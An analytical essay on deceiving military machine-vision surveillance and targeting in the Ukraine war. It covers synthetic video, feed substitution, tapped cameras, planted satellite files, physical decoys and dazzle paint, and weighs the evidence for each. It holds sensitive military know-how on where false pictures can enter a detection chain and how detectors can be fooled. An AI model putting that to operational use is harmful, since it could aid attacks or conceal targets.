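# Synthetic video as a means of deceiving machine-vision surveillance and targeting

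## How video becomes a target, and what deception tries to change

Synthetic video is footage that a generative model produced wholly or partly, including real footage with generated objects inserted. It concerns armies not only because it might fool people, the focus of most public discussion, but also because software now does much of their surveillance. Drones, fixed cameras and satellites deliver more video than analysts can watch, so militaries use programs that mark vehicles, guns and soldiers in it and pass the results to whoever decides what to attack. Collecting and interpreting information about an adversary is called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

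False footage fed into the targeting process could draw fire onto empty ground or hide a real column among fake ones. There is very little public evidence that anyone has done this to a working targeting system. Related deceptions are much better documented. Soldiers have fooled cameras with dummy vehicles for generations, and researchers have fooled detection software with altered images in laboratories. Neither proves that generated video would work in the field, so for every claim it matters whether the effect was observed in war, shown in a laboratory or only proposed.

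### One clip, from camera to decision

Ukraine's DELTA is a useful example because its owners publish a lot about it. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, describes it as a secure platform that shows friendly and enemy positions on a live map, lets units share intelligence and helps them coordinate drones. The platform includes Vezha, a module for streaming video, and a detector that grew out of a defence ministry project called Avengers. Suppose a reconnaissance drone working with DELTA films a truck on a forest road.

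The camera receives light, or heat if it is thermal, and outputs a series of frames. The frames usually come with a record of the time, the aircraft's position and the direction of the lens, which software needs to convert a point in the image to a location on the map.

The data link carries the frames from the drone to a ground station. Video is bulky, so equipment on board compresses it first, which removes fine detail. A poor connection also loses frames. The people and software later in the chain all work from this reduced copy.

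The next stage is the detector, software that marks objects in each frame and gives each one a class and a score. For the truck, it outputs a box around it, the label "truck" and a score. Developers train such software on labelled examples. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons* that it has 5 million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the resulting detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The targets in an earlier announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, were vehicles and equipment that the software had found in video from drones and fixed cameras.

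A tracker receives the boxes and links those that belong to one object into a path across frames. Typical trackers predict where the truck's box should appear in the next frame, pair that prediction with the closest similar box, and drop the path if no box turns up for a while. A false box that appears in only one frame rarely becomes a path, so tracking removes many random errors, but it does not remove an error that persists from frame to frame and moves as a truck would.

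The platform then combines the path with other information. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a press report on DELTA, describes drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images being brought together in one place. Our clip supplies a truck's position and heading at a given time, and the platform marks the truck on a map along with any other evidence from the same area. Radio traffic from that wood would make the truck more believable, but radio silence proves little, since crews can keep their radios off.

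A person reviews the marker and the clip, then forwards the target or discards it. In the case described in the press report, a duty officer entered a Russian soldier's coordinates into a computer, and a diamond-shaped marker appeared on a map that all nearby units could see. Within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent footage of the attempt, with its coordinates, to drone crews in two neighbouring units, making the footage from one strike the input to the next decision.

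The reviewer is a weaker check than it sounds, because the reviewer usually sees the same footage the detector processed. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told UNITED24 Media in *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that a system should be able to justify the course of action it proposes. That would help a reviewer catch a haystack labelled "tank", but it would not give the reviewer an independent view of the scene.

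How much of the chain runs without a person depends on the weapon. The ministry says that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are already striking targets, and it describes two common ways of using the models. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone corrects its own course in the final stage of flight. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area and detects a target there independently, as Shelter, a Ukrainian outlet, reports from the same announcement. However, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, reports that remote human operators still flew the drones on the battlefield as of July 2026. The two accounts are consistent if the first use is the usual one and the second is still rare, but the ministry's announcement does not settle that. The difference matters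 here because in the second case there may be nobody between the detector's output and the attack.

The United States divides the work in a similar way. Business Today's *Inside Project Maven* describes the Pentagon programme, which dates from 2017, as software that highlights objects in drone video and other imagery for analysts to verify. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

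### What the detector's numbers mean

The detection score usually runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the pixels in a box match what the model learned to label as a truck. The software discards any box that scores below a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and a small set of invented counts can illustrate the consequences.

Suppose testers run a detector over 1,000 clips, of which 100 contain one real truck each and 900 contain no target. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector finds the truck in 70 of the 100 clips. It also reports a truck in 45 of the 900 empty clips, never more than one per clip.

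- Recall, the share of real targets that the detector finds, is 70 out of 100, or 70%.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of target-free clips in which the detector reports a target, is 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- Precision, the share of reported targets that are real, is 70 out of 115, or about 61%.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, nearly four reports in ten are wrong because empty clips far outnumber clips with trucks. Suppose raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves 50 real trucks and 9 false ones. The false-alarm rate drops to 1% and precision climbs to about 85%, but the detector now misses half the trucks. That might be acceptable to a unit short of ammunition, but probably not to one expecting an attack. An adversary can also lower precision, since each decoy or generated truck that clears the threshold adds a false report.

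These definitions help in interpreting the ministry's best-known claim, that its detector finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. Janes, a defence publisher, attributes the claim to a ministry release of 10 August 2026, so it is best treated as a developer's figure for its own product. The figure measures recall, which alone is a poor measure of quality, since a detector that marked everything as a target would score 100%. One announcement gives the 70% as a share of all enemy targets, and another as a share of the enemy equipment visible in Vezha's video streams. The second reading is much more plausible, and it excludes any equipment that no drone filmed.

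### Two kinds of deception

The standard definitions come from *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study that a group at the US Naval Postgraduate School wrote for the CIA. In it, Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". They say the deceiver has three goals, which are to shape what the target believes, then to influence what the target does, and finally to benefit from it. Historians often credit a deception with success once it meets the first goal, but Daniel and Herbig argue that only the third should count.

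Experiments that only show detection software marking a generated tank as a tank do not meet this standard, because the detection has not yet changed what anyone believes or does.

Daniel and Herbig also describe how a false signal reaches commanders. It enters a channel, such as a newspaper, a spy or a reconnaissance satellite. Monitors on the other side pick it up, analysts interpret it, and gatekeepers decide what the commanders will see. The channel may garble the signal, or the other side may misread it, dismiss it or never receive it. In a system like DELTA, software has taken over part of this staff work. The detector serves as a monitor, and the threshold partly serves as a gatekeeper, because a detection that scores below it may never reach a person. A false truck can therefore fail to deceive for ordinary reasons, such as heavy compression or a drone camera pointed elsewhere.

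The two authors nonetheless concluded that deception usually benefits the deceiver, because targets eagerly look for signs of the enemy's intentions and a deceiver can supply them. Their evidence was historical, mostly cases of one human staff deceiving another, and they conceded that it is usually impossible to determine how much a deception influenced a given decision. It would be a stretch to apply their conclusion to software without examining it.

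Daniel and Herbig distinguish two variants of deception. Ambiguity deception, or "A-type", leaves the adversary unsure which of several pictures is true. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, Italy, the eastern Mediterranean and other parts of France, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans. Misleading deception, or "M-type", makes the adversary confident in one false picture. In 1941 Germany presented its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain, and Stalin was wrongly certain that an ultimatum would precede any attack.

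Most real cases fall between these poles. Daniel and Herbig place Fortitude South, the Allied pretence that the main landing would come at Calais, about three quarters of the way towards pure misdirection, because German commanders still covered other beaches. They also noticed that a misleading deception tends to become ambiguous when the target delays choosing. US Army planners still use the same two types of deception. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* summarises an Army manual that lists delay and paralysis among the effects of raising an enemy's uncertainty.

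This distinction could apply to video, though this is only a proposal. Showing a dozen phantom columns on a dozen roads would create ambiguity, while showing one convincing column on the wrong road would misdirect the adversary. Creating ambiguity looks easier because the false columns need only be plausible enough that nobody dares ignore them. Misdirection requires the adversary to commit its forces on the basis of a single account, which is hard to achieve when it is also receiving radio intercepts and satellite images.

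Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, report that US doctrine treats the enemy's ISR system as a means of reaching the decision-maker and not normally as the target itself. They describe deception more broadly, as targeting the human mind, the machines that humans rely on, or both. The doctrine fits a chain that ends with a duty officer, but it fits less well when a drone searches an area and selects a target by itself, because the drone is then both the ISR system and the decision-maker.

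### Ruse and perfidy

The law of war permits most of this. Article 37 of the 1977 *Additional Protocol I* to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing adversaries by perfidy, which means inviting them to trust that the law protects them or requires them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust. Generated footage of tanks on an empty road would be a ruse, but using generated footage of ambulances to hide an armed column until it could open fire would be perfidy, at least if the footage fooled a person.

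It is less certain whether the same holds when it fools only a machine, since Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe". In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that it does. They say that software that holds fire because it classified a convoy as medical has relied on the signal in the relevant sense, and that armies would otherwise have an incentive to build systems that disregard protective signs. Their reading is persuasive, but it is the argument of three scholars, who acknowledge that a strict reading of "believe" would leave a gap.

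### Resemblance

By July 2026 Russian forces had begun to paint military trucks with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys of the Radionavigation Laboratory explains that such trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may not recognise them. The stripes have been observed in the field, but their effect on detectors is, in his account, an expectation and not a measurement. His reasoning does follow from how detectors work. They score an image by its resemblance to the training images, without testing whether the scene existed, so a real truck can score low if it looks like nothing in those images, and a truck that never existed can score high if it looks like many of them.

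## The four places where a false picture can enter

A detector scores resemblance, so it will mark a convincing false truck however the picture reached it. Getting the picture there is often the harder part of the deception. In the example of the truck on the forest road, a deceiver could put a dummy on the road, replace the video on its way to the ground station, or plant a false file among the archived and purchased images that analysts compare with drone footage. A less obvious route is a camera that an army secretly taps, because the camera's owner still decides what it shows. Each route requires different access, and a protection that closes one may do nothing to close the others.

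### The scene in front of the lens

Changing what the camera films takes the least technical skill. The deceiver needs ground that the adversary is watching, time to prepare it unobserved, and some idea of when the drone or satellite will pass. Armies have long done this in the field with dummy vehicles and paint.

Encryption and proof that the footage came from a particular device do not help here, because a trustworthy camera on a secure link will still deliver an authentic recording of a wooden tank. The adversary has to detect the decoy some other way, for example by viewing it again from a different angle or by using a sensor that responds to something other than visible light.

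A deceiver can also use the scene to mislead software that runs on the drone itself. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of video from a Ukrainian first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that its pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. The drone locks onto its target and carries on after the signal fails. Guidance software of this kind takes its frames straight from the camera, so an adversary who tampers with the radio link can change what the pilot sees but not what the software reads. After the lock, only the scene can mislead the software. If more drones finish their attacks this way, physical deception will probably become more valuable relative to tampering with the signal.

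Generated video has almost no role in faking the scene in front of the camera. Someone would have to play the clip on a surface big and bright enough for a drone to film, and there appears to be no public record of an army trying this.

### The link between camera and viewer

Feed substitution means replacing or altering a video stream between the camera and the person or machine reading it. Reports from the front tend to confuse it with intercepting the video or jamming the radio link. Interception gives the adversary information and jamming blinds the viewer, but only substitution can give the viewer a false picture.

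Intercepting drone video is well documented on both sides. Livingstone (2026), in *Tiny Ukrainian receiver intercepts Russian drone feeds in real time*, reports that a pocket-sized receiver lets Ukrainian drone crews watch live video from Russian unmanned systems. That claim comes from the receiver's makers, but Euromaidan Press describes the same kind of interception in the other direction. Small drones are easy to intercept because many have little protection. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, note that consumer drones often transmit video without encryption, and that limits on size, weight and power rule out many safeguards that larger aircraft can carry.

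Noise is just as well documented. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes visiting a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026. Front-line FPV drones still mostly used analogue video, whose signal is easy to find and overpower because it is broad and strong. One engineer told him that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot by filling the screen with "snow", not to seize control of the drone.

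The evidence for substitution is much weaker, and most of it goes back to a claim from August 2024. The Russian site www1.ru, citing the Telegram channel Oboronka, reported that electronic warfare units had tested a system at the front that intercepts a drone's video channel and replaces the camera's picture with another. According to Oboronka, the soldiers mostly transmitted footage of Barack Obama dancing, speeches by Vladimir Putin, or the "Immortal Regiment", a procession in which Russians carry portraits of relatives who fought in the Second World War. Five drones reportedly fell during the tests, and Oboronka described the equipment as a prototype.

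Even if the report is entirely true, it describes a poor example of deception. The clips were ordinary recordings unrelated to the battlefield, and nothing in the report suggests that a generative model made them. The reported effect was like that of jamming, in that the operator lost control and the drone fell. A pilot who suddenly sees Obama dancing knows that something is wrong, so nobody was misled about where the enemy was. Daniel and Herbig would not count the incident as deception, since it skipped the stage of shaping what the target believes.

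It is harder to judge whether this happened at all. It is plausible, because a transmitter strong enough to obscure an analogue picture with noise might also be able to transmit a different picture. But www1.ru names no unit and cites no second source, and a Telegram channel that celebrates Russian weapons has an incentive to exaggerate.

The claim came back in July 2026, when a senior scout in a Russian artillery regiment, callsign Piton, told the state news agency TASS that "curtains" (*shtory*) had appeared at the front and were changing the picture that Ukrainian strike-drone operators see. Lenta.ru's *ВС России остановили летевшие к Белгородской области дроны ВСУ с помощью «штор»* (2026) repeats his account without checking it. He said that the drones lose their way and never reach their targets, a claim absolute enough to warrant caution.

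The nickname suggests that the scout may only have been describing jamming in loose terms. Schwennesen uses "Shtora-type" for a family of Russian jammers that produce the snow on pilots' screens. 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones* cites Sergey Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", who describes a Russian system with what looks like the same nickname as part of an effort to suppress the video channel. This is a guess, and neither Schwennesen nor Beskrestnov rules out a device that can also insert pictures. Still, their accounts of blinding should outweigh a soldier's remark to a state agency, because both men study the equipment.

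A convincing substitution would be much harder to carry out than the one in the Telegram story. The false frames would have to show the place the drone was flying over, in the right light and season, and shift when the pilot turned. A pilot would quickly notice if the picture didn't respond to the controls. Footage bound for a platform like DELTA would also have to match the record of time, position and lens direction sent with it, or the software would put the fake truck in the wrong place on the map.

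There are documented cases of outsiders breaking into live video, but apparently no confirmed case of anyone putting false pictures into a surveillance feed. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which Mint carried as *Video cameras are everywhere—and now they are being hacked for war*, describes Ukrainians who joined a videoconference of Russia's industry ministry in 2026 and asked an obscene question. Days later they published footage of themselves hacking the stream of an army-recruitment talk to students and threatening the audience with death if they went to fight. Unlike someone substituting a surveillance feed, these intruders wanted to be noticed. Sharifi and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers injected control commands, rather than pictures, into a drone over a badly protected wireless connection.

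Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the video. Authentication proves cryptographically that footage came from a particular device and has not been altered since, so the receiver can reject frames from anywhere else. Neither prevents jamming. Both tend to come with digital video, which Schwennesen describes as clearer and more resilient than analogue but slower and more expensive. A delay of 100 milliseconds rather than 20 can make a front-line pilot's attack fail, so many units accept the weaknesses of analogue.

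Other units have dropped the radio link and fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. In *Ukraine war* (2024), Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, explains that such a drone emits no radio signal to track and that its video stays sharp under interference. To replace the video, an adversary would need access to the cable or the equipment at either end.

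But the cable runs only between the drone and the pilot. From there, the video travels over other networks to the detector and the duty officer. An intruder on those networks could in principle alter only the detector's copy, and the pilot would have no reason to suspect anything. This would be a far more useful deception than anything the Telegram channel described, but it would require breaking into a military network, and no public report describes a break-in used this way.

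### Files from archives, social media and image suppliers

Intelligence staffs also rely on footage they did not film, such as old recordings, social media posts and pictures bought from satellite companies. To plant a false file among these, a deceiver may need only a social media account or an eager buyer. Getting a false picture into a commercial supplier's catalogue is harder and probably takes a break-in or an insider.

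The best-documented success of false footage in this war took this route, though no one has reported that it involved AI. Russian intelligence services had ordered the killing of Denis Kapustin, commander of the Russian Volunteer Corps, which fights on Ukraine's side. The Kyiv Independent reports that news of his death on a combat mission came out on 27 December 2025, and that Ukrainian military intelligence revealed on 1 January that he was alive. ArmyInform's *Half a million dollars for a video* (2026) quotes the agency's description of the film it had made to support the story. One strike drone flew into a minibus Kapustin was supposedly riding in, and a second filmed the burning vehicle. The agency says the Russian side believed the video and paid the half-million-dollar bounty.

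That account comes entirely from the side that profited, but if it is accurate, the deception meets all three of Daniel and Herbig's goals, because the Russians believed something false and acted on it, and the deceiver gained. The film was easier to believe because the news of Kapustin's death was already public. The people who accepted it had also paid for this result and had no control over the cameras that supplied the proof. The case doesn't show how detection software would have treated the clip, because the film only had to convince people.

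AI-altered files circulate at the front. They include Russian footage of a claimed village capture. A regimental commander lost his post over the footage in July 2026, according to a source cited by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW).

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025) is the fullest treatment of what generated files might do to an opposing army. Meier wrote the report for the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. It deals with still images, and Meier labels its military examples as hypothetical.

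One of them involves HIMARS, a US-made truck-mounted rocket launcher. Meier discusses earlier work by Mathys and colleagues on how an adversary might generate pictures of these launchers. An army could release images that appear to show launchers where there are none, which would be misleading deception in the terms used earlier. It could also release enough images to leave its opponent unsure how many launchers it owns, which would be ambiguity deception. The advantage is that no one has to build or transport a dummy.

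The example leaves out how the photograph is located. Photographs from social media have no trustworthy position attached, so an analyst has to work out where they were taken, usually by matching hills, buildings and roads to satellite pictures. Generated surroundings would have to pass that comparison. Generated military vehicles also tend to contain mistakes, and Meier mentions launchers with the wrong number of axles or out of proportion to the truck beneath them. The report does not test whether any detector would accept such images.

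In the other, more ambitious hypothetical, an army buys commercial satellite images, and its opponent breaks into the supply chain and covertly adds generated ones. The army is not prepared to check whether the images are authentic, so it relies on them. In Meier's account, the false images lead commanders to make bad decisions, which cause internal friction and investigations, and the army loses the initiative. In the worst case, it underestimates the enemy force in some area and suffers heavy casualties there. Besides adding tanks, a false satellite image could therefore hide real ones by showing empty fields, which a dummy cannot do.

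Researchers have already made images of this sort. Meier cites one project that generated satellite views of Scotland from public map data and a 2025 model called Text2Earth that can produce views of any part of the globe and add infrastructure to them. The break-in, however, is hypothetical, and the report gives no example of one.

The scenario also fits poorly with another passage of the same report, where Meier distinguishes sensor images, such as reconnaissance photographs, from images used to influence people. He expects the effect of generative AI on sensor images to be mostly limited to training data, and its effect on influence to be substantial. But a commercial satellite picture is a sensor image, and in his own scenario generated ones mislead commanders. The two passages can be reconciled if the dividing line is control. An army that owns the camera and the link can trust the output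 fairly well, but an army that buys the output gets a file that somebody may have changed on the way.

Meier also suggests that masses of generated images could overload the analysts who search public sources, or hide one genuine picture that reveals, for example, the position of an air defence unit. His precedent is the Islamic State's advance on Mosul in 2014, when the group flooded social media with images and video of its convoys. He thinks this probably helped to paralyse Iraqi decision-making by exaggerating how many troops and vehicles were approaching and from how many directions. That effect did not require generated footage, and it is difficult to separate from the Iraqi army's other problems. Meier also judged in March 2025 that producing realistic images in large numbers was still very difficult, because a person had to check each one. That obstacle may be smaller now.

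A false file can also do damage after the operation it was made for, because developers train detectors on stored footage, as Ukraine did with frames from DELTA. Meier cites studies in which image classifiers trained on generated pictures did worse than those trained on real ones. But the developers in those studies knew what they were adding, so the studies do not show what a few hidden fakes would do to a large archive.

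The most important protection for files is control over where they come from. An army can buy images directly from the satellite operator instead of through resellers, order the same area from two companies and compare the results, and record everyone who handles a file. Social media allows no such control. Meier recalls a Soviet story that a US Army laboratory had created AIDS, which first appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983. It spread through the press of other countries and picked up a sham scientific paper, and by 1987 an American television network was referring to it. A clip reposted from one platform to another loses its origin in the same way, but much faster.

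### A tapped camera whose owner has noticed

Armies now spy through other people's cameras, and the footage goes straight to the adversary's analysts. According to the Journal's investigation, the world has about 1.2 billion internet-connected cameras. The investigation also reports that Israel hacked Iranian traffic cameras, helping its forces gather intelligence for the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026. Iranian-linked groups broke into more than 250 sensitive security cameras in Israel the same year. In 2024 Russian hackers took over residential webcams in Kyiv, and Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said they meant to find targets and correct missile fire.

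Software analyses some of this footage. In July 2026 two Dutch intelligence services warned that Russian state hackers were tapping cameras across Europe to follow arms deliveries to Ukraine. A second-hand account, 24tv.ua's *Російські хакери зламують приватні камери, щоб стежити за постачанням зброї*, says that the hackers use image recognition to pick out vehicle types and unit markings, and combine footage from many cameras to map supply routes. *Ρωσία*, an article on the Greek site enikos.gr that relays The Telegraph's report of the same warning, adds that most owners did not know their cameras had been compromised.

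An owner who knew that an intruder was watching through the camera would be in an unusually good position to deceive. The owner would not have to break into anything, because the intruder has already connected to the camera and chosen to trust it. The owner would need to discover the intrusion, hide that discovery, and then supply a believable picture for as long as the intruder keeps watching. The picture could be an old recording, a generated stream, or the real view with the vehicles removed. Shutting the intruder out with passwords and software updates protects the owner but also ends the chance to mislead. The intruder has few protections, mainly comparing the stream with other sources. If the camera signs its footage, the intruder might also be able to use the signature to check whether the owner altered the stream after it left the device.

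There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone feeding a decoy stream through a tapped camera. The documented responses are all attempts to stop the spying. The SBU says that since 2022 it has secured, reoriented or blocked about 40,000 cameras that posed a risk. In northern Israel, a poultry farmer found that the app for the webcam outside his chicken coop had switched to Arabic. The camera had a view of security forces moving along the Lebanese border, and Israel's cyber directorate helped him secure it and angle it away from them. The Dutch services warned organisations with cameras along military routes so they could take their own measures.

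The absence of a known case is weak evidence that it has never happened, since anyone who managed it would have good reason to keep quiet. The Journal verified the locations in the hacked footage it reviewed and looked for signs of manipulation. But hackers had published much of that footage, and they choose what they publish. A decoy that worked might still be unnoticed in an intelligence file.

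There are also practical reasons to expect few cases. Most owners of hacked cameras are households and businesses that do not know about the intrusion and could not run a deception if they did. A security service that wanted to try would have to leave a hacked camera running near real troops for weeks, and a failed deception would do immediate damage. The false footage would also have to match what nearby cameras showed. The Dutch warning describes hackers correlating many cameras along a route, so they could notice if a false convoy did not reach the next camera a few minutes later, or if a real convoy was missing from one camera but visible on others.

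A service that controlled a whole stretch of road could get around this without altering the video. It could drive empty trucks or tow dummy vehicles past every camera in turn, and each camera would record the same false convoy at the right time.

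## Physical decoys and paint in front of the camera

A convoy of empty trucks deceives a row of cameras because the cameras are filming real trucks. The war in Ukraine has produced more public cases of physical decoys than of any other way to put a false picture into a video feed, so decoys are the baseline for judging generated video. A wooden radar casts a real shadow, keeps its proportions as the drone circles it, and passes through the same compression as the trees around it, whereas the maker of a generated clip has to imitate all of these effects.

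Armies change the scene in two ways. Imitation creates a target where there is none, which adds false reports and lowers a detector's precision. Dazzle paint leaves a real target in full view but covers it in bold patterns, so that it no longer looks like the images on which developers trained the model (it is "out of distribution"). The detector then misses real targets, which lowers its recall. Russia has used both approaches to protect its aircraft. According to RFE/RL, it laid tyres on the wings of real aircraft, which made them look less like aircraft, and painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

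### Why a rough copy is good enough

Ukraine relies on the US-made Patriot air defence system to stop Russian ballistic missiles, and Russia constantly hunts it. Ukrainian units protect their Patriots with dummies made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment, according to an analysis for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army air defence officers deployed with the American group that assists Ukraine. The officers call most of these decoys "medium fidelity", meaning that a reconnaissance drone at altitude can't tell them from real Patriots.

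Crude decoys work mostly because the drones looking for them send low-resolution video. Air defences threaten the expensive surveillance aircraft that carry the best cameras, and both sides contest the radio spectrum, so they fly cheaper drones that they can afford to lose. If a frame 1,280 pixels wide shows 640 metres of ground, for example, each pixel covers half a metre, and a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide takes up about 16 pixels by 5. A badly fitted hatch is smaller than a single pixel, and compression blurs the picture further. At that scale, a crude dummy with the right outline, colour and shadow is almost as convincing as a detailed one. Flying lower would reveal the flaws, but it would also expose the drone.

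Alexander and Burlison argue that a decoy doesn't have to fool anyone for long, because by the time someone recognises it, the real unit has already fired or moved. They open with a Russian strike on a supposed Patriot radar, after which military bloggers notice interceptors that seem to be made of wood and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck to the wreck. They set the story in eastern Ukraine but give no date or exact location, so it is probably best read as an illustration.

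A team also stays near the dummy to move the fake radar and launchers, so that the site looks inhabited. After a strike, people tend the decoys as though they had lost something valuable. Real Patriot units strictly limit their radar and radio emissions, so a silent dummy doesn't look suspicious.

The evidence that the decoys work is suggestive. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still defending itself with them. The two officers think this demonstrates the decoys' success, but the evidence is weaker than that, because officials can exaggerate without having been fooled, and a "system" in a Russian claim may be a single launcher or radar instead of a whole battery. The officers give no count of strikes on dummies. They work with the Ukrainians,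 so their testimony is informed, but it concerns Russian drone crews and analysts. They mention weapons with automatic recognition as a further reason to use decoys but report no case of a Patriot dummy fooling one.

### Aircraft that could not fly

A single strike in 2023 provides much firmer evidence, but for a narrower claim. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* (2023) examines a video dated 30 November 2023. In it, a Lancet, a Russian drone that circles an area before diving into its target, hits what appears to be a Ukrainian Su-25 ground-attack jet at an airbase near Kryvyi Rih. Russian channels first presented the strike as a genuine kill.

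The carefully made dummy stood in a blast pen and had the grey pixelated camouflage of Ukrainian Su-25s, with blue and yellow identification panels and imitation fuel tanks. Closer inspection showed a tarpaulin in place of the cockpit glass, flimsy landing gear, odd shadows, and engine housings that hung beneath the wings instead of blending into them. The Lancet's camera gave a close view of the dummy only as the drone flew into it. A second drone, reportedly an Orlan, observed from high above.

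The Russians also had good reason to expect a jet there. A Lancet had destroyed a MiG-29 at the same base that September, and another Su-25, apparently a real one, was hit in October.

It is less clear exactly whom the dummy fooled. An operator normally steers a Lancet by its video, but the base was about 45 miles from the front, and The War Zone suggests that the crew used either a relay or fixed coordinates. If they used coordinates, the dummy fooled whoever had chosen them from earlier imagery. Nothing in the account points to detection software. The only measured effect is that Russia used one Lancet on a fake. The War Zone thinks the strategy "seems to be effective", but one video can't show whether a real jet survived as a result, or how many crews recognized the dummy and flew on, because those crews would have had no strike to film.

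A similar case followed in January 2026. *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, describes a strike by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, on an apparent F-16 at an airfield near Kropyvnytskyi, about 200 kilometres behind the front. Some Russians celebrated, but the air intake was the wrong shape, the wings sagged, and Rubicon itself acknowledged that it had hit a fake. It remains unclear whether the crew knew this before the strike, since a crew might attack a suspected dummy on the chance that it was real.

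Ukraine also has real F-16s that cannot fly, many of them supplied by the United States for training. If it parked one as a decoy, the aircraft would have no sagging wings to notice. A detector would be correct to label it "F-16", but treating it as a threat would be an error.

### Dummies for drones and dummies for their operators

The decoys Russia put out in late 2026 are more relevant to machine vision, because reporters think some were meant to deceive software. On 9 November, UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported that Russian troops were mounting mock guns and gunners on disused vehicles along roads in border areas. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes the same practice in occupied Ukraine, citing The Moscow Times, which relied on Russian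 and Ukrainian monitoring channels. The published photographs show pickup trucks carrying uniformed, helmeted mannequins beside imitation machine guns. The decoys resemble the mobile teams that Russia posts along its supply roads to shoot down drones. One Ukrainian channel also reported roadside dugouts with mannequins inside.

Both outlets suggest that the mannequins are meant to distract drones that recognise targets themselves. UNN names the Hornet-2, an American drone that can pick out targets independently, according to Russian military bloggers. But this purpose is an inference from the timing and location, since Ukraine had been striking those roads heavily since May. The mannequins could also have the opposite effect on a human pilot. UA.News says they are meant to provoke attacks on false targets, but a pilot who mistook them for a real gun team might avoid that stretch of road.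 Data could distinguish the two effects, but UNN says there is no reliable information on whether the tactic works.

The dummy launchers reported in December had a clearer purpose, which was to mislead Ukrainian drone crews. Defense Express reported on 2 December (*russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*) that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had published footage of a fake Kozerog, a mobile launcher that is fairly easy to recognise from the air. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said that when drone crews search for a Russian artillery weapon that has just fired, they first find a dummy left in the open, while the real weapon is nearby and much better hidden. In another case, the Russians made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired and kept the working tank in a separate shelter.

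This is misleading deception in Daniel and Herbig's sense, and it is cleverer than leaving a wooden launcher in a field. The shelling is real, so the drone crew is already looking for a weapon, and the dummy draws its attention to a false one. Falin describes people as the target of the deception and gives no figure for how often they fall for it. The brigade exposed this dummy, but it can't report any that it still believes are real.

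### Stripes

Russian military bloggers posted the first photographs of the zebra-striped Russian trucks in late May 2026. Todd Humphreys could only predict the paint's effect on detectors. By 1 June, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had described two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

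The name comes from the First World War. In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle painting, which protected ships by using bold shapes to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope. That history is a poor guide to the trucks, however. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a Defense Express assessment that recognition software doesn't make the visual estimates of distance and movement that naval gunnery relied on.

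The model's output depends on its training images. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. For Russian trucks, those would include forest green and the letter Z. Replacing them with black and white stripes may lower the score below the threshold. Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory calls this reliance on a few specific features "brittleness".

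The closest thing to official confirmation is a remark about tyres that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, made in September 2024. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. Her remark suggests that someone had tried it, but she gave no error rates in the passage that Newdick and others quote.

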